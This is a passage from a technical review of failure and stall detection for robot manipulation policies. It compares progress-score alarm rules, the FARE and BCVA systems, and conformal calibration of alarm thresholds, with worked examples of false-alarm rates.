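The table shows the speed below which a policy triggers the alarm even when it works steadily and correctly:

| Standard deviation of the gain | 20-step window | 60-step window |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 80% of expert speed | 93% |
| 5 steps | 50% | 83% |
| 10 steps | No alarm, even in a full stall | 67% |

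A slow policy is therefore more likely to fail the test when the estimator is more accurate or the window is longer. With a standard deviation of 5 steps, a policy at 70% of the expert's speed passes with a 20-step window but fails with a 60-step one. Improving the estimator or lengthening the window to detect stalls more reliably could therefore cause many false alarms on a slow but competent policy.

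The lag that Bhardwaj and colleagues measure has a similar weakness, because it keeps growing when a policy is slower than the expert, even if the policy succeeds. At 80% of the expert's speed, a policy on a 100-step task is 0.10 behind at step 50 and 0.25 behind when it finishes at step 125. In their simulated tests, they set the threshold on held-out demonstrations, which do not show how slow the policy is.

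A simple correction is to replace k with the policy's typical gain in its own successful rollouts. The monitor then needs some rollouts with known outcomes as well as demonstrations. A single correction factor is not enough if the policy is slow only in some parts of the task, such as lining up a grasp.

### Success rates and false alarms

Du and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate, precision or recall. Their only evidence about the alarms is plotted examples and a chart of how long attempts lasted. Most alarms came before the time an expert would need to grasp and lift an object, which they interpret as early detection of bad grasps. False alarms on good attempts would produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, they would have had to let the policy continue after some alarms and record how often it succeeded.

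A higher success rate does not fill this gap. Landeg and Tambe describe the effect of a recovery system with a simple formula:

change in success rate = c · F − b · S

F and S are the shares of rollouts that fail and succeed without recovery, c is the share of failures that the system recovers, and b is the share of successes that it spoils. If 60% of rollouts succeed without recovery, three very different systems produce the same gain:

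| Failures recovered | Successes spoiled | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0% | +14 points |
| 50% | 10% | +14 points |
| 65% | 20% | +14 points |

The false alarm rate can be higher still, because a false alarm does not always spoil a rollout. If the arm retracts from a good grasp attempt and succeeds on the next one, it loses only time. A system with a 40% false alarm rate that spoils one in ten of the interrupted runs loses 4% of its successes. This probably applies to much of Du and colleagues' testing, where retracting an empty gripper does little harm and recovery does not count toward the time limit.

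Sheng and colleagues ran their monitor on 400 rollouts without intervening, to measure false alarms separately from the effect of recovery. It detected all 208 failures and raised false alarms on 18% of the successes (3% to 37% depending on the task). Their full recovery system still produced no detectable gain on three of the four tasks.

They also measured how much of the apparent benefit of recovery is luck. A policy that samples its actions can fail once and succeed the next time in the same scene. Of the hammer-task rollouts that had failed without recovery, 63.5% succeeded with it, but 43.2% succeeded when the researchers reran the policy without it. Bellman-Guided Retrials gives the policy up to 20 fresh starts per trial, although nearly all the object-lifting trials used fewer than four. Part of its advantage over the policy alone must therefore come from the extra attempts, regardless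 of how good the alarm is.

False alarms also become less tolerable as the policy improves. Landeg and Tambe give the example of a policy that succeeds 124 times for every failure on one group of tasks. If false alarms spoiled 1% of those successes, more successes would be lost than could be gained by recovering every failure. Du and colleagues worked with policies that failed often, in conditions designed to make them fail, so their results do not show whether the same alarm would help a reliable policy.

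The tolerance for false alarms falls further when recovery takes more work. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates when it is worthwhile to stop a robot and reset the whole scene after an alarm. A correct alarm saves only the rest of an attempt that would have failed, while a false one discards an attempt that would have succeeded and adds a reset. For the policies tested, even a detector that recognized every failure immediately could have a false alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3% before the resets stopped being worthwhile. Retracting an arm takes much less work than a reset, so Bellman-Guided Retrials can tolerate more false alarms, but without a measured rate nobody can tell how close it is to its limit.

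## Detecting stalls, declines and oscillation in progress scores

The expected-gain test needs an estimate of how fast the task should go. Many monitors use simpler rules that flag patterns in the progress score, such as a flat stretch, a fall or repeated swings.

The simplest rule, raising an alarm whenever the score is below a fixed minimum, works badly. Every rollout starts near 0, so a minimum of 0.30 triggers an alarm before the robot has moved, while a minimum low enough to avoid this misses most failures. Scores can also dip later in successful rollouts. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a robot often passes through low-value states while it makes contact, lines up a part or adjusts its grasp, without needing intervention.

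### Comparing the rules on one rollout

Suppose a robot normally takes about 20 seconds to put a cup on a shelf, and a monitor scores it once a second. In this invented rollout, the gripper closes on air at second 8:

| Seconds | Scores | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0.00, 0.05, 0.10, 0.16, 0.22, 0.28, 0.34, 0.40 | Reaches for the cup |
| 8–12 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.43, 0.42, 0.42 | Misses the grasp and hovers |
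| 13–16 | 0.15, 0.36, 0.16, 0.37 | Backs away and returns, twice |

The rules raise their first alarms at different times:

| Rule | Condition for an alarm | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum | Score below 0.30 | Second 0 |
| Slope | Rise of less than 0.04 over the last 4 seconds | Second 11 |
| Deadline | Score below 0.50 at second 12 | Second 12 |
| Decline | Score at least 0.20 below the highest of the last 10 seconds | Second 13 |
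| Reversals | Range above 0.25 and more than three changes of direction in the last 10 seconds, ignoring changes under 0.05 | Second 16 |

Leaving aside the fixed minimum, the slope rule is the fastest here, raising an alarm three seconds after the missed grasp. Which rule is fastest depends on the failure. If the robot had dropped the cup late in the task and the score had fallen from 0.80 to 0.40 within a second, the slope and decline rules would both have reacted immediately. The deadline rule would not have reacted, because the robot had already met its deadline. The decline rule cannot raise an alarm at the start of a task, because a score that has not yet reached 0.20 cannot fall by 0.20.

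In simulation, the slope rule used by Wagh and colleagues caught 95% of failures with a false alarm rate of 7%. On the real arm, they instead used a deadline rule, which raised an alarm if the score had not reached 0.45 by the middle of a skill. The deadline rule caught 50% of failures and raised false alarms in 26% of successes. The two tests differed in too many other ways to show that slope rules are better than deadlines.

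Deadlines tend to give late alarms. Bhardwaj and colleagues measure how far a robot lags behind schedule, which works like a moving deadline because the expected progress rises over time. Early in a rollout, even a robot that has achieved nothing is only slightly behind. With a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, their monitor had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the simulated episodes, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end.

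A deadline does not require a progress score. When Sheng and colleagues replaced their check for a nearly motionless arm with a timer, success across three tasks fell by 2.2 percentage points. They consider the two results equivalent, although success on one task fell by about five points.

### Reasoning on Call

*Reasoning on Call* (Cen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses changes in the progress score over time to decide when a policy needs help from a large general-purpose model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Consulting that model about every movement would be slow and expensive, so a smaller monitor built on Robometer scores the rollout's progress within the current subtask, such as picking up one block.

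The monitor first applies a median filter, which replaces each score with the middle value of a short run of scores and so removes isolated spikes. It then checks the last 64 steps for three patterns:

- **Decline:** the score falls, with a threshold of 0.2.
- **Oscillation:** the highest and lowest scores differ by more than 0.25, and the score changes direction more than three times, not counting small changes.
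- **Stagnation:** all scores stay within a range of 0.1.

The stagnation rule effectively sets a minimum speed. A subtask that takes more than 640 steps at a steady pace advances by less than 0.1 in 64 steps, so it would trigger an alarm even if nothing were wrong. The rules also catch some setbacks late. If the score drops by 0.15 and then stays flat, the drop is too small to count as a decline, and the range is too large to count as stagnation until the scores from before the drop have left the window.

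The oscillation rule catches different additional cases depending on how the monitor measures a decline. If the monitor measures from the highest recent score, as in the cup example, a drop of 0.25 already triggers the decline rule, so the oscillation rule adds only scores that climb unevenly. If the monitor compares the scores at the start and end of the window, the oscillation rule also catches a robot that keeps returning to the same point.

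The monitor produced 2.77 progress scores per second overall, with 7.10 per second when it only scored progress and 0.53 when it also wrote a proposal for the next subtask. On a robot that takes 20 steps per second, the 64-step window would last 3.2 seconds and hold about nine scores at the overall rate, but only one or two at the slowest rate.

After an alarm, the robot pauses its planned movements while GPT-6.1 Sol reviews the situation. The model can let the policy continue, shorten the planned sequence, adjust the arm's position or the gripper, or control the robot itself until it confirms the subtask's outcome. It can also change the plan, for example by rejecting a move to the next subtask because the current one is unfinished. Before the policy resumes, the system discards the old action chunk and generates a new one from fresh images. A false alarm therefore adds a pause and a model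 call, but it need not disrupt a good grasp.

On nine simulated tasks that require memory, with 100 trials each, the policy and monitor succeeded in 63.7% of trials without these reviews and 98.1% with them. On a real arm, the reviews raised successes from 17 to 22 out of 30. The full system also calls the model before every grasp or release and whenever the monitor proposes a new subtask, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the progress rules. The checks before grasps and releases alone might account for much of the gain.

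### FARE

FARE, the recovery system in *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models*, monitors a policy that predicts future camera images along with its movements. After each action chunk, the progress model Robo-Dopamine compares the images from before and after it and outputs a change in progress, p, between −1 and 1. FARE combines these changes into an accumulated score, P:

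new P = P + (1 − P) · p, if p is 0 or more

new P = P + P · p, if p is negative

A positive p raises the score by a fraction p of the work that remains, and a negative p lowers it by a fraction |p| of the work already done. For example, if the score is 0.60, a p of 0.2 raises it to 0.68 and a p of −0.2 lowers it to 0.48. This keeps the score between 0 and 1.

FARE keeps two counters. The short one counts consecutive chunks in which p is at most 0.03, and triggers at two. The long one counts consecutive chunks in which P fails to beat its previous peak by more than 0.03, and triggers at three. An invented example shows why it needs both:

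| Chunk | p | Accumulated score | Short counter | Long counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0.44 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | −0.10 | 0.45 | 1 | 3 |

The robot makes a little progress in chunk 4, which resets the short counter, but it never exceeds its earlier peak. The long counter detects this after chunk 5.

The long counter becomes too strict near the end of a task. From a peak of 0.95, a chunk has to complete more than 60% of the remaining work to reset the counter, and from a peak of 0.97 or higher, no chunk can reset it. A robot that finishes with a slow insertion could therefore trigger the counter while working correctly.

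FARE also checks the robot's state before intervening. If an arm has moved and its gripper has opened or closed substantially during the last chunk, the robot may be in the middle of a grasp, so FARE waits and checks again after the next chunk. This check does not protect a robot that is slowly pushing a plug into a socket with its gripper closed.

### Revising the stored history

FARE's recovery changes the policy's stored history of images and actions, which influences every new prediction. After a missed grasp on a microwave handle, for example, this history may lead the policy to keep pulling as if the robot held the handle, even though the current image shows that it does not.

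FARE rolls the stored history back to an earlier point. It considers only points that are at least two chunks old and no later than the last chunk that made clear progress. Among these, it chooses the one whose images best match the current scene, scoring each point by the camera that matches worst. It then rebuilds the history up to that point and discards the rest. The robot does not move back, and the policy still receives the latest real images.

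Discarding history can also remove useful information, so FARE compares keeping the full history, keeping only the part up to the chosen point, and deleting all of it. The policy predicts images and movements under each option. FARE favors options with more predicted progress and penalizes those where the first predicted image does not match the current scene or the arm would barely move. In one plotted rollout, the shortened history scored 0.50, the empty one 0.33 and the full one 0.25.

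On the simulated benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, FARE raised the average success rate from 91.5% to 93.2% in the easy setting and from 90.2% to 92.4% in the hard one. On a real two-armed robot that folded towels, stacked blocks and sorted vegetables, it raised the number of successes from 43 to 50 out of 60 trials. The real-robot gain could be due to chance because there were so few trials.

### Testing the trigger separately

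A version of FARE without the trigger, which compared the three options at every decision, had a success rate of 91.0%. This was slightly below the 91.5% of the policy alone and 2.2 points below the full system, so waiting for signs of trouble worked better than constant revision. However, there was no test with the same number of revisions at random moments, so the result does not show how accurately the trigger identifies when to revise.

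*Reflex*, the system that replays stored action chunks to save computation, gives similar evidence. To detect stalls, it matches recent observations to successful rollouts and measures how far the match has advanced. Adding this check raised success on ten long simulated tasks from 84.6% to 86.2% with one policy and from 78.6% to 85.8% with another. With the check, *Reflex* called the full policy for only 6% and 9% of decisions, respectively, but this evaluation also lacked a comparison with an equal number of calls at random times.

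Deng and colleagues tested a rule based on the recent trend against one without it. Their system decides when to take over from a robot that is still learning by trial and error. Its risk score adds up how far the recent changes in value fall short of an expected rate:

risk = (1 − V) · Σ γⁱ · (ε − ΔVᵢ)

V is the current value, ε is the expected gain per step, and ΔVᵢ is the actual gain i steps ago. The factor γ is below 1, so older steps count less. Without this trend, the system reacted to brief dips, and the final success rate on two real tasks fell from 95% to 85%, a difference of four successes with 20 test episodes per task. People also had to control the robot for 16.9% of the training steps instead of 11.1%.

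The factor 1 − V makes the rule less sensitive as the task nears completion. The same stall counts one ninth as much at V = 0.9 as at V = 0.1. FARE's long counter does the opposite. Lower sensitivity near completion reduces false alarms during a final insertion but makes a real jam there harder to detect.

Better timing does not always raise success. When Wagh and colleagues replaced their monitor with the exact times of the handovers between skills, the success rate on three-skill sequences fell from 26.5% to 22.6%. They concluded that the quality of the recovery limited their system.

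### Pauses that are part of the task

In the cup example, a robot that pauses to line up its grasp and then succeeds could produce the same scores up to second 12. Any rule that uses only these scores and raises an alarm on the failed rollout by then would also raise one on the successful rollout. To tell the two apart, the monitor has to wait longer or use other evidence.

*CoTacWAM* (2026) notes that a plug meets strong resistance both when it slides into place and when it jams against the socket panel, so neither a pause nor a peak in force proves a failure. Its detector, a small recurrent network, uses the history of touch forces and arm movements to estimate whether the contact is making progress. It confirms a failure only if its score stays high for a sustained interval. On recorded insertions, it detected 95.0% of failures. Automatic retries raised the number of successful insertions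 on a real robot from 10 to 16 out of 20.

Force can also reveal failures that the cameras miss. *Facet-0* (2026) describes a part that the robot must press until it locks. The gripper can hide the part, so a slight misalignment looks identical to a correct fit. A force sensor in the wrist distinguishes the two cases because, in a jam, the force keeps rising after the part stops moving.

Where extra sensors are unavailable, the wait before raising an alarm should depend on how often stalls resolve themselves. In long simulated household tasks, *CoachSI* (2026) found that 97% of continuations from a stalled state made no further progress within 320 steps. An alarm in such a task is likely to be correct, and waiting much longer gains little. By contrast, some of the rollouts that triggered the monitor in Sheng and colleagues' tasks recovered on their own.

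### What smoothing and persistence cost

Smoothing and persistence both suppress brief disturbances by delaying the alarm. In the cup example, requiring the slope to stay too flat for three scores in a row moves the alarm from second 11 to second 13. Adding a median filter over the last three scores moves it to second 14, so the alarm comes six seconds after the missed grasp instead of three.

The same filter delays the decline alarm from second 13 to second 15, because a single low score is never the middle value of three. If the monitor required three low scores in a row, the decline alarm would not go off while the robot kept backing away and returning, because every other score is high. Such a monitor needs a separate rule for reversals.

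The delay in seconds depends on how often the monitor scores. Wagh and colleagues' monitor scores every 0.15 seconds, so waiting for two more scores adds only 0.3 seconds. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) also waits for three consecutive readings, but with one of its policies each reading covers ten robot steps. FARE is much slower because it scores only once per action chunk, and computing a chunk took 6.9 seconds on average in its tests. If the robot waits for each chunk, the short counter takes about 14 seconds of computation to trigger and the long one about 21, plus the robot's movement time.

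FARE also adds one to each counter whether a chunk makes no progress or undoes most of the robot's work, so it takes as long to respond to a cup rolling towards the edge of a table as to a hovering arm. A monitor could instead respond to a large drop in score after one or two scores and wait longer before treating flat scores as a stall.

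## Setting the threshold and limiting false alarms

Every alarm rule has at least one number that the designer must choose, such as the minimum rise in the slope rule. A team with labeled failures and successes can try many settings and count the missed failures and false alarms for each. With only successful runs, the team can still limit false alarms, but it cannot measure how many failures the monitor will miss.

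### BCVA: tuning on labeled failures

*Asking for Help* (Gokmen, Ho and Khansari, February 2023) describes an early example of tuning on failures, Behavioral Cloning Value Approximation (BCVA). BCVA monitors mobile robots that open latched doors in office buildings. The robot has to drive up to a closed door, turn the handle, push the door open and enter the room. After an alarm, it stops and asks a remote operator for help, so one person can look after several robots.

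Gokmen and colleagues used about 2,900 successful demonstrations and about 9,000 policy rollouts. A person labeled each rollout as a success or a failure when it ended. The rollouts took place over several months in more than 50 meeting rooms, with more than 100 versions of the policy. They trained the monitor on all the demonstrations and 75% of the rollouts, and tested it on the remaining rollouts, which numbered more than 2,000.

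A steps-left target has no natural value for a run that never succeeds. BCVA instead uses a signed, discounted target:

G = r · γ^Δ

Here r is 1 if the run succeeds and −1 if it fails, Δ is the distance to the end of the run, and γ is a discount factor below 1. With an invented discount of 0.98 per frame and ten frames per second, the targets are:

| Time before the end | Run that succeeds | Run that fails |
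|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| 5 seconds | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| 1 second | 0.82 | −0.82 |

For a given image, the estimator learns roughly the average target of similar images. A value near 0 can therefore mean that the end of the run is far away or that success and failure are equally likely. The discount also limits how early an alarm can come. Suppose the threshold is −0.15. Five seconds before the end, the average reaches the threshold only if at least about 71% of similar-looking runs fail. Ten seconds before the end, the average stays above the threshold even if all of them fail.

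Gokmen and colleagues tried measuring Δ by elapsed time, the robot's movement and the change in the camera image. Time did slightly worse than the other two. They suspect this is because a time-based target assigns different values to nearly identical images of a stuck robot.

The policy and the monitor share one image encoder, which feeds an action output and a value output. Only the demonstrations train the action output, since the policy should not copy movements from failed runs. Both demonstrations and rollouts train the value output, so the failures also help shape the shared encoder.

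The baseline was a classifier that learned to label every frame of a failed run as a failure, including frames from before anything had gone wrong:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 73% | 74% | 82% | 0.73 |
| BCVA, time | 82% | 81% | 87% | 0.81 |
| BCVA, movement | 84% | 79% | 88% | 0.82 |
| BCVA, image change | 86% | 81% | 89% | 0.83 |

These figures depend on the alarm rule, which has two settings: a threshold for the value and the number of consecutive frames for which the value must stay at or below it. In a threshold sweep, Gokmen and colleagues tried many combinations of these settings on labeled rollouts and counted the correct alarms, false alarms and misses for each. F1 was highest, at 0.83, when the rule required a value of at most −0.15 for 20 frames, or 2 seconds. Waiting only half a second lowered F1 to 0.81. For robots in daily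 use, they also required the chosen setting to catch a few failures they had picked out as particularly concerning.

The results are probably slightly optimistic, because Gokmen and colleagues appear to have tuned the settings on the same rollouts they used for scoring. This effect should be small, since they had over 2,000 rollouts and only two numbers to tune. They also describe splitting the data by rollout rather than by policy or room, which is a larger concern. The test may therefore measure how well the monitor works on familiar policies in familiar rooms, and it could perform worse in a new building.

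### Checking BCVA's false alarm rate

The introduction to the BCVA paper reports false requests for help in as few as 14% of successful runs, but the table implies a rate of about half that.

Let f be the share of test rollouts that failed. Correct alarms then make up 0.81f of all rollouts, and misses make up 0.19f. A precision of 86% means 14 false alarms for every 86 correct ones, so false alarms make up 0.81f × 14/86, or 0.132f. Misses and false alarms together are the 11% of rollouts that the monitor got wrong:

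0.19f + 0.132f = 0.11

This gives f = 0.34, which means that 66% of all rollouts were successes and 4.5% were false alarms. The false alarm rate is therefore 0.045/0.66, or about 7%. Rounding in the published figures could move this to between 6% and 8%, but not to 14%. A false alarm rate of 14% would have meant a precision of only 75%. The 14% in the introduction matches the share of alarms that were false, which is one minus the precision.

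### Rare failures and precision

The calculation also shows that about a third of the test rollouts failed. The policy that Gokmen and colleagues describe for use with the monitor succeeded 85% of the time, so only 15% of its runs failed. With recall R, false alarm rate A and a share f of rollouts that fail, the precision is:

precision = R · f / (R · f + A · (1 − f))

The table applies BCVA's recall of 81% and its unrounded false alarm rate of 6.85% to 1,000 rollouts of policies that fail more or less often:

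| Share of rollouts that fail | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 275 | 45 | 86% |
| 15% | 122 | 58 | 68% |
| 5% | 41 | 65 | 38% |
| 1% | 8 | 68 | 11% |

For the 85% policy, nearly one alarm in three would be false. To keep 86% precision with a policy that fails 5% of the time, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.7%. This assumes the remaining failures are as easy to detect as the earlier ones, but recall may fall too if engineers fix the obvious failures first.

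The best threshold also depends on how often the policy fails. Gokmen and colleagues report 97% recall with "57% false positives". At least 57% of successful runs would trigger an alarm, whether that figure is a share of successes or of alarms. In the earlier example, catching one more failure was worth up to 15 more false alarms. Raising recall from 81% to 97% adds about 6 false alarms per additional failure caught if the policy fails on 34% of runs, which would save time overall, but about 18 if it fails on 15%, which would waste time.

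F1 does not account for how much time each false alarm or missed failure wastes. A team that knows these times can instead choose the setting in the sweep that wastes the least time overall, given the failure rate of the policy it is about to run.

### Calibrating on successful runs

Many teams cannot collect thousands of labeled rollouts, and a new policy may not have failed often enough to support a threshold sweep. With split conformal prediction, a team can set the threshold using only successful runs held out of training. The method requires an alarm score that rises as a run looks more suspicious, such as how far the robot lags behind schedule.

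A rule that waits for several readings can also be written as a threshold on a single score. For BCVA, the alarm score at each frame could be the negative of the highest value in the last 20 frames. This score reaches 0.15 exactly when all 20 values are at or below −0.15. The designer has to fix the window length of 20 frames in advance or choose it on other data.

The calibration uses the maximum alarm score from each run. The monitor raises an alarm during a run if and only if this maximum exceeds the threshold, so setting the threshold from these maxima controls false alarms over the whole run.

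Suppose there are N successful calibration runs, with their maxima sorted from smallest to largest. The key assumption is that these runs and the next successful run are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The maximum of the next run is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 possible places in the order. For a target false alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration maximum, where

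k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Ignoring ties, the next run exceeds this threshold only if its score is among the highest N + 1 − k of all N + 1 scores. The chance of this is (N + 1 − k)/(N + 1), which is at most α. This bound does not depend on the score distribution or the estimator's quality.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, used this method with 19 runs per task and a 5% target. Here k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. A new successful run triggers an alarm only if its maximum is the highest of all 20 runs, and the chance of that is 1 in 20. On 80 other successful runs across four tasks, their main detector raised two false alarms, a rate of 2.5%. Both came from the same task, where the rate was 10%. When they trained the detector four times with different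 random seeds, the false alarm rate averaged 4.7%.

With 10 runs and a 5% target, k = 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, which rounds up to 11. There are only 10 maxima, so no finite threshold meets the target. The lowest target that 10 runs can support is 1/11, or 9.1%. Agia gives the correct formula in a proof, but in a real-robot test set the threshold at the 95th percentile of only 10 runs. That threshold is no higher than the largest of the 10 maxima, so its expected false alarm rate is at least 9.1%.

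The "+ 1" in the formula matters most when there are few runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* by Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) sets the threshold at the plain 90th percentile of the maxima from 10 runs per task on a real robot. That percentile falls between the ninth and tenth values, depending on how the software interpolates, so the expected false alarm rate is between 9% and 18%. The formula above would give the tenth value and keep the rate at 9%.

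### A guarantee on average

The 5% limit is an average over many possible sets of calibration runs. A team has only one set, which may by chance produce a threshold that is too low.

With 19 runs and the largest maximum as the threshold, the true false alarm rate exceeds 10% only if none of the 19 runs comes from the most suspicious-looking 10% of successful runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of this is 0.9^19, or 13.5%. By the same reasoning, there is a 38% chance that the true rate is above the 5% target. More runs reduce the risk of a large error:

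| Successful runs | Threshold for a 5% target | Expected false alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | – | – |
| 19 | Largest maximum | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| 50 | Second largest | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 99 | Fifth largest | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 199 | Tenth largest | 5.0% | 0.4% |

To be 95% sure that the true false-alarm rate is at most 10%, a team can set the threshold at the highest score seen across 29 successful runs. For a limit of 5%, it needs 59 runs. The stricter limit tends to raise the threshold, and a higher threshold usually misses more failures.

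Bad luck can also make the threshold too high. One score that Huang and colleagues tested measures how widely a policy's proposed actions vary. At its calibrated threshold, it raised no false alarms in 80 successful runs and caught 29% of the failures. With thresholds chosen afterwards to allow 5% false alarms on each task, it caught 54%. Results published with thresholds chosen in hindsight can therefore make a detector look much better than it would be in use.

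Results from very small calibration sets vary widely. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) set thresholds from seven normal runs of a two-armed robot handling data-center cables and tested them on seven others, repeating this for 32 random splits of the runs. They aimed to leave 85% of normal runs without an alarm. The average share without an alarm ranged from 65% to 88% across seven detectors, and each detector's share varied between splits with a standard deviation of 17 to 36 percentage points. Ward and colleagues attribute the mismatch with the target to the small number of normal runs.

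### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold works poorly if the alarm score normally changes over time. Suppose the score in successful runs averages 0.10 at second 5 and 0.40 at second 15, when it also varies more. A threshold set above the normal scores at second 15 won't trigger an alarm for a score of 0.30 at second 5, even though that is three times the average at that point.

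A time-varying band solves this by measuring each score against what is normal at that moment. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, use such a band with a detector for long tasks. From n successful calibration runs, they first compute the average score at each time step t:

μₜ = (1/n) · Σ sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾

Here sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the score of run i at step t. A second quantity, σₜ, reflects how much the scores normally vary at that step. Each run then gets a single number, its largest deviation above the average in units of σₜ:

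Rᵢ = maxₜ (sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ − μₜ) / σₜ

The (1 − α) quantile of these numbers, q, sets the height of the whole band:

δₜ = μₜ + q · σₜ

The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score reaches δₜ. In the example above, suppose σₜ is 0.02 at second 5 and 0.10 at second 15, and q is 2.5. The threshold is then 0.10 + 2.5 × 0.02 = 0.15 at second 5 and 0.40 + 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.65 at second 15. A score of 0.30 at second 5 now triggers an alarm. Because each run contributes only its largest deviation, the method can limit false alarms over the whole run, as with a constant threshold.

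The limit holds exactly only if q and the average are computed from different runs. Zhang and colleagues compute both from the same runs. Each calibration run pulls the average towards its own scores, so calibration runs tend to deviate less from the average than new runs do, and q tends to be too low. The effect is small with hundreds of runs but can matter with ten. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the shape of the band from the demonstrations and using the calibration runs only to set its height.

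They also compared the two kinds of threshold directly. The table shows two versions of their own detector and the score based on variation in the policy's actions:

| Score | Constant: failures caught | Constant: false alarms | Band: failures caught | Band: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own detector, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% | 87.5% | 0.0% |
| Own detector, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0.0% | 50.6% | 5.0% |
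| Variation in actions | 29.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 17.5% |

The band did not help consistently, and for the third score it was worse on both counts. A band assumes that the same moment in two runs corresponds to roughly the same part of the task. If one robot reaches the cup at second 5 and another at second 9, the band compares reaching with grasping. The normal spread at each moment may then be wide enough to hide real failures. A progress monitor can reduce this problem by using a score that accounts for the stage of the task, or by indexing the band by progress instead of time. But if the band is indexed by progress, a stalled robot stays at the same point and never reaches the part where its lateness would show.

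### When the guarantee no longer holds

The guarantee covers only runs that are exchangeable with the calibration runs, and a change of scene is enough to break exchangeability. Römer and colleagues calibrated several detectors on successful runs under normal conditions, aiming for about 10% false alarms. They then tested the detectors mostly under changed conditions, such as a new camera angle, sensor noise or additional objects on the table. One detector, which measures disagreement between two copies of the policy, raised false alarms in 19% of successful runs. Two others, which measure how unusual the policy's observations are, did so in 42% and 46%. On the real robot, where the changes were items such as fruit or a pan in the background, one of these two raised false alarms in about 60% of successful runs.

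None of these detectors estimates progress, so the figures do not show how much a progress monitor's false alarm rate would rise. But progress estimators can also make errors on unfamiliar images, so a team that moves its robot to another room should record new successful runs there before relying on the old threshold.

Updating the policy has a similar effect. Gokmen and colleagues trained BCVA on rollouts from earlier policies and assumed that each new policy would be strictly better than the last. Under that assumption, the learned value is too pessimistic for the new policy, which makes false alarms more likely. Calibrating on human demonstrations instead of policy rollouts creates a similar mismatch. In Huang and colleagues' data, the typical maximum score was 2% to 8% lower in successful policy rollouts than in demonstrations, so a threshold set on demonstrations would have been slightly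 too high. If the monitor measures lag, a threshold set on demonstrations can instead be too low, as in the earlier case of a policy slower than the expert.

Calibration runs can also be too alike. Taking one maximum per run deals with the strong correlation between neighboring time steps, but it does not help if the runs resemble each other, for example because they were all recorded in one morning with the same cup and the same light. In the extreme case where scores differ only from day to day, 19 runs from one day contain no more information than a single run. A run on another day is then as likely as not to exceed the threshold, so the expected false alarm rate is 50% instead of 5%. Five runs on each of ten days are therefore more informative than 50 runs on one day. Ward and colleagues list hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior among the reasons a threshold may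 need adjusting over a long deployment.

Limiting the false alarm rate for each run does not keep it equally low over a longer job. If a job consists of ten skills and the monitor has a 5% false alarm rate on each, up to half of otherwise successful jobs could contain a false alarm, or about 40% if the false alarms are independent. Calibration should therefore use the monitor's maximum score over the whole job. Calibrating on individual readings makes the problem worse because each run contains many readings.

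The guarantee on false alarms does not cover retries, because a robot that has just recovered from an alarm starts from a situation that does not occur in uninterrupted calibration runs. A team can address this by running the whole system, including recovery, during calibration.

Adding a second detector can also increase false alarms. Agia's Sentinel stops the robot if either of two detectors raises an alarm, so in the worst case the overall false alarm rate is the sum of their individual rates. On a simulated task in which robots cover an object, each detector alone had a false alarm rate of 7%, and the two together had 11%. To stay within 5% overall, a designer could calibrate each detector to 2.5%, but this requires at least 39 successful runs, compared with 19 for calibrating to 5%.

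### Choosing the target level

The designer is supposed to fix α in advance, based on how many false alarms users can accept. For each detector and benchmark, Zhang and colleagues instead tried 15 values between 0.02 and 0.90 and kept the one with the best balanced accuracy in cross-validation. Balanced accuracy includes recall, so choosing α this way requires labeled failures, even though the threshold itself comes from successful runs.

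If the failures used to choose α are separate from the calibration and test runs, the limit on false alarms still holds at the chosen level, but users may not accept that level. On tasks from the BEHAVIOR Challenge, the procedure selected α = 0.20 for the final version of the detector, which allows false alarms in up to one in five successful runs. If the same runs are used both to choose α and to report accuracy, the reported accuracy is too optimistic.

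On the other two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO-Long and ManiSkill-Long, the selected level was α = 0.02. A guarantee at that level requires at least 49 successful calibration runs, but the data split that Zhang and colleagues report implies about 25 for LIBERO-Long and about 10 for ManiSkill-Long. With that many runs, the lowest false alarm rates that can be guaranteed are about 4% and 9%, so α = 0.02 was a tuning setting and not a guaranteed false alarm rate.

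### Missed failures

Conformal calibration on successful runs does not limit the number of missed failures. A monitor that never raises an alarm meets any false alarm target, and so does a correctly calibrated monitor that assigns random scores. For example, Huang and colleagues adapted Ward and colleagues' score, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next camera images, and applied it to the fixed camera. It raised one false alarm in 80 successes, well within the 5% target, but caught only 5 of 320 failures.

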